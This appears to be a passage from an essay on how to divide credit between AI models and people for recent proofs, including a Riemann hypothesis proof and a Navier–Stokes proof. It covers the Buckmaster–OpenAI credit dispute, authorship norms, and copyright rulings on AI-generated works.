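Greco's point about explanations accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. The proof came in 2026 rather than 1926 because of the model, since brilliant mathematicians had been trying all along. It came from Alpöge rather than someone else with access to Claude because of what Alpöge knew and chose to try. Marcus is mostly explaining why the proof came from Alpöge, while the commenters who spoke of pulling a trigger were explaining why it came in 2026.

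People also disagree about how much of an achievement the proof is. Marcus called it inelegant because it was 250,000 pages long, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later said the number was a joke and the real length is about 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share, which a huge formal file is not. The hypothesis is proved either way, but if they are right about what mathematicians want from proofs, much of the credit could still go to whoever explains this one.

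### Needing someone to set the task

Marcus also writes that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, the human mathematician wouldn't have been needed to guide the process. Somebody asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and somebody also suggested how to go about it, but Marcus treats these as the same kind of help.

Needing to be asked is a lack of autonomy. Most employees work on problems that other people give them, and a doctoral student whose adviser picks the topic can still be brilliant. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates autonomy separately from how well a system performs and how many tasks it can handle, so a model that never starts anything unprompted could score very high on the other two. Its developers may have wanted it to wait for instructions.

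Needing guidance after the task is set counts against a model's ability at that task. But it is weak evidence about general intelligence, at least if the standard is an ordinary person or even an ordinary mathematician. No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis without help either, and Alpöge's need for a collaborator on this problem doesn't rule out general intelligence.

Marcus's argument is stronger if intelligence includes choosing problems. A researcher who could solve any problem on request but couldn't tell which were worth solving would lack something important. We can test a model for this skill by asking it to propose problems and having experts judge them. A model that chooses badly when asked lacks the skill, while one that chooses well but never does so unasked lacks only initiative.

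The August attempt offers a little evidence here. Sumner set one problem and Claude ended up with a result on another. It proposed writing up that result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work, so it could at least tell that a by-product was worth keeping. When the problem is famous, setting the task is also the smallest part of the prompter's contribution, since anyone can find the Riemann hypothesis on a list of unsolved problems.

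### Ten thousand agents and a rumor

OpenAI found its next problem on such a list. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, announced that it doesn't. The fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time if a smooth force acts on it.

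OpenAI's account begins on September 1, when its researchers heard rumors that two of the Clay Institute's problems had been solved. They had a new internal model that was doing unusually well in mathematics, so they tried it on all the open Clay problems. Many agents ran on the model at once, and they could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. In two of them the statement to prove is that the flow stays smooth, and in the other two it is that the flow can break down. The researchers gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents, so the prompts didn't reveal which kind was true.

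They also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents from the others to it and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

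About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 of them had a proof. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

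The researchers' decisions mattered, but they were managerial. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the researchers, says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, the team couldn't have steered the agents toward an answer, as Hans's questioners steered him. Its largest contribution may have been the computing power, and mathematicians usually thank those who pay for their research without listing them as authors.

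Much of the method came from people outside OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they produce a point where the speed becomes infinite. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also names Fan Zheng and notes that OpenAI's paper cites this earlier work.

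### Two versions of September

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results he and Alpöge had found together. They had worked for about a year with several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to a smooth force for the Euler equations. By August 22 they had a proof checked in Lean. Buckmaster called the first model-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", so they were rewriting it for human readers when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress.

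Buckmaster and OpenAI give different accounts of what happened:

| Point in dispute | Buckmaster's version | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI started | It sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached it | It had heard only rumors that two prize problems had been solved, and wanted to test a new model |
| Human input | Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" turned out to be untrue | The team couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
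| The pair's drafts, which they had put into Codex | He asked whether the model had trained on them and got no answer | Neither researchers nor agents saw them |
| Alpöge's name | Bubeck twice said that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, but thought that an employee of Anthropic shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's |

The two accounts of the human input may both be accurate. OpenAI itself says that people chose the problems, moved the agents around and passed ideas between groups. People therefore contributed a lot if this management counts, but very little if only mathematics does.

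Whether OpenAI used the drafts is harder to settle. Buckmaster did not accuse it of doing so, and OpenAI says that it accessed no specific user data. But in its announcement, OpenAI also conceded that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, might have helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI later investigated and concluded that the pair's previous two months of Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. OpenAI had not published the material behind that investigation or the agents' full logs, and no independent inquiry had resolved the matter.

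Comparing the proofs doesn't resolve it either. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the basic approach, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Two teams starting from the same papers would probably end up with similar methods even if neither had seen the other's work. The Euler results differ more, because only the pair's needs an outside force.

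The dispute exposes a weakness in dividing credit between a model and a prompter. Anything that enters the weights before someone poses the problem counts toward the model's share. If the pair's drafts had been used in training, their ideas would have looked like the model's own, and no measurement of OpenAI's prompts could have revealed it. OpenAI says this didn't happen, but anyone who develops an unpublished idea with a company's model has to rely on that company's word.

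OpenAI recognized the pair's priority on their Euler result and said it would not claim the prize. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck went further and offered the pair all the academic accolades for Navier–Stokes. Another proposal would have made Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, but he refused. Had he accepted, the byline would have shown who could explain the proof, but not who had found it.

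### Whose name goes on the paper

A byline normally implies several things about an author. David Holmes, a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, lists some of them: the author had the idea, wrote the text, takes responsibility for errors, can answer questions and deserves a better reputation if the work is good. A language model can have the idea and write the text, but it can't take responsibility in the way a person does.

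AI companies assign credit in different ways. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers "OpenAI", Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. After OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Bubeck defended OpenAI's practice by objecting that the whole company had made the result possible, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) agrees with Bubeck about the Erdős paper but expects harder cases.

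Bubeck has a point if the prompters did little that other employees couldn't have done. The same reasoning would be unfair to Alpöge, whose choice of direction seems to have mattered a great deal. A company name also doesn't show how the work was divided, so readers can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

Most publishers don't accept an AI system as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, goes further and says that both credit and responsibility belong to humans. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this as a political position and doesn't claim that it follows from the concept of an author. That seems right, because a community can have good reasons to let only people sign papers, but that decision doesn't determine who had the ideas.

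The mathematician Tim Gowers took a different view of the Erdős result. He wrote that the model had used some difficult mathematics by humans, but that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, and nobody should. Likewise, mathematicians cite the theorems they use but don't count those theorems' authors as authors of the new result.

Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires more detail. A person must take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it the contributor understands. These rules separate several of the roles on Holmes's list without requiring anyone to combine them into a single share of credit.

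### What copyright protects

Courts and copyright offices have to decide who, if anyone, owns a work. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't make a user the output's author. A prompt conveys ideas, and copyright protects only their expression. The system determines most of that expression and can produce different results from the same prompt.

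The Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt left the cat's breed, coloring and pose to the system, which also added a human hand nobody had asked for. The Office took the same view of revising the prompt and trying again, which it compared to rolling dice repeatedly. It also did not accept that people become authors of an output by choosing to keep it.

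Other contributions do count. If someone uploads a drawing and the finished picture still recognizably contains it, they own that part. People can also own their edits and selection and arrangement of generated material. In 2023 the Office applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney. It protected Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. In early 2025 it registered the selection and arrangement of the parts of *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image the artist made by repeatedly choosing regions of a generated picture and having a program refill them.

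So in the Office's view, picking the best of 256 pictures does not qualify for copyright, but picking several pieces and arranging them can. Measuring the selections in bits would not produce this distinction. Jason Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register it because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated, and he sued the Office in 2024.

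In the leading American case, Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named a machine as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the appeals court didn't consider this argument because he had raised it too late. The ruling therefore doesn't decide how much a prompter must do to count as an author.

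Other countries may grant copyright for prompting that the US Copyright Office would probably compare to rolling dice. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court found that a man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a woman owned the copyright in it. The court reasoned that his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, reflected his own judgement.

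Copyright is a poor guide to credit for discoveries because it doesn't cover ideas. A mathematician who thinks of the decisive lemma and lets a model write the proof gets no copyright. Someone who wrote a readable explanation of Alpöge's proof would own the copyright to the explanation, but nobody would own the theorem.
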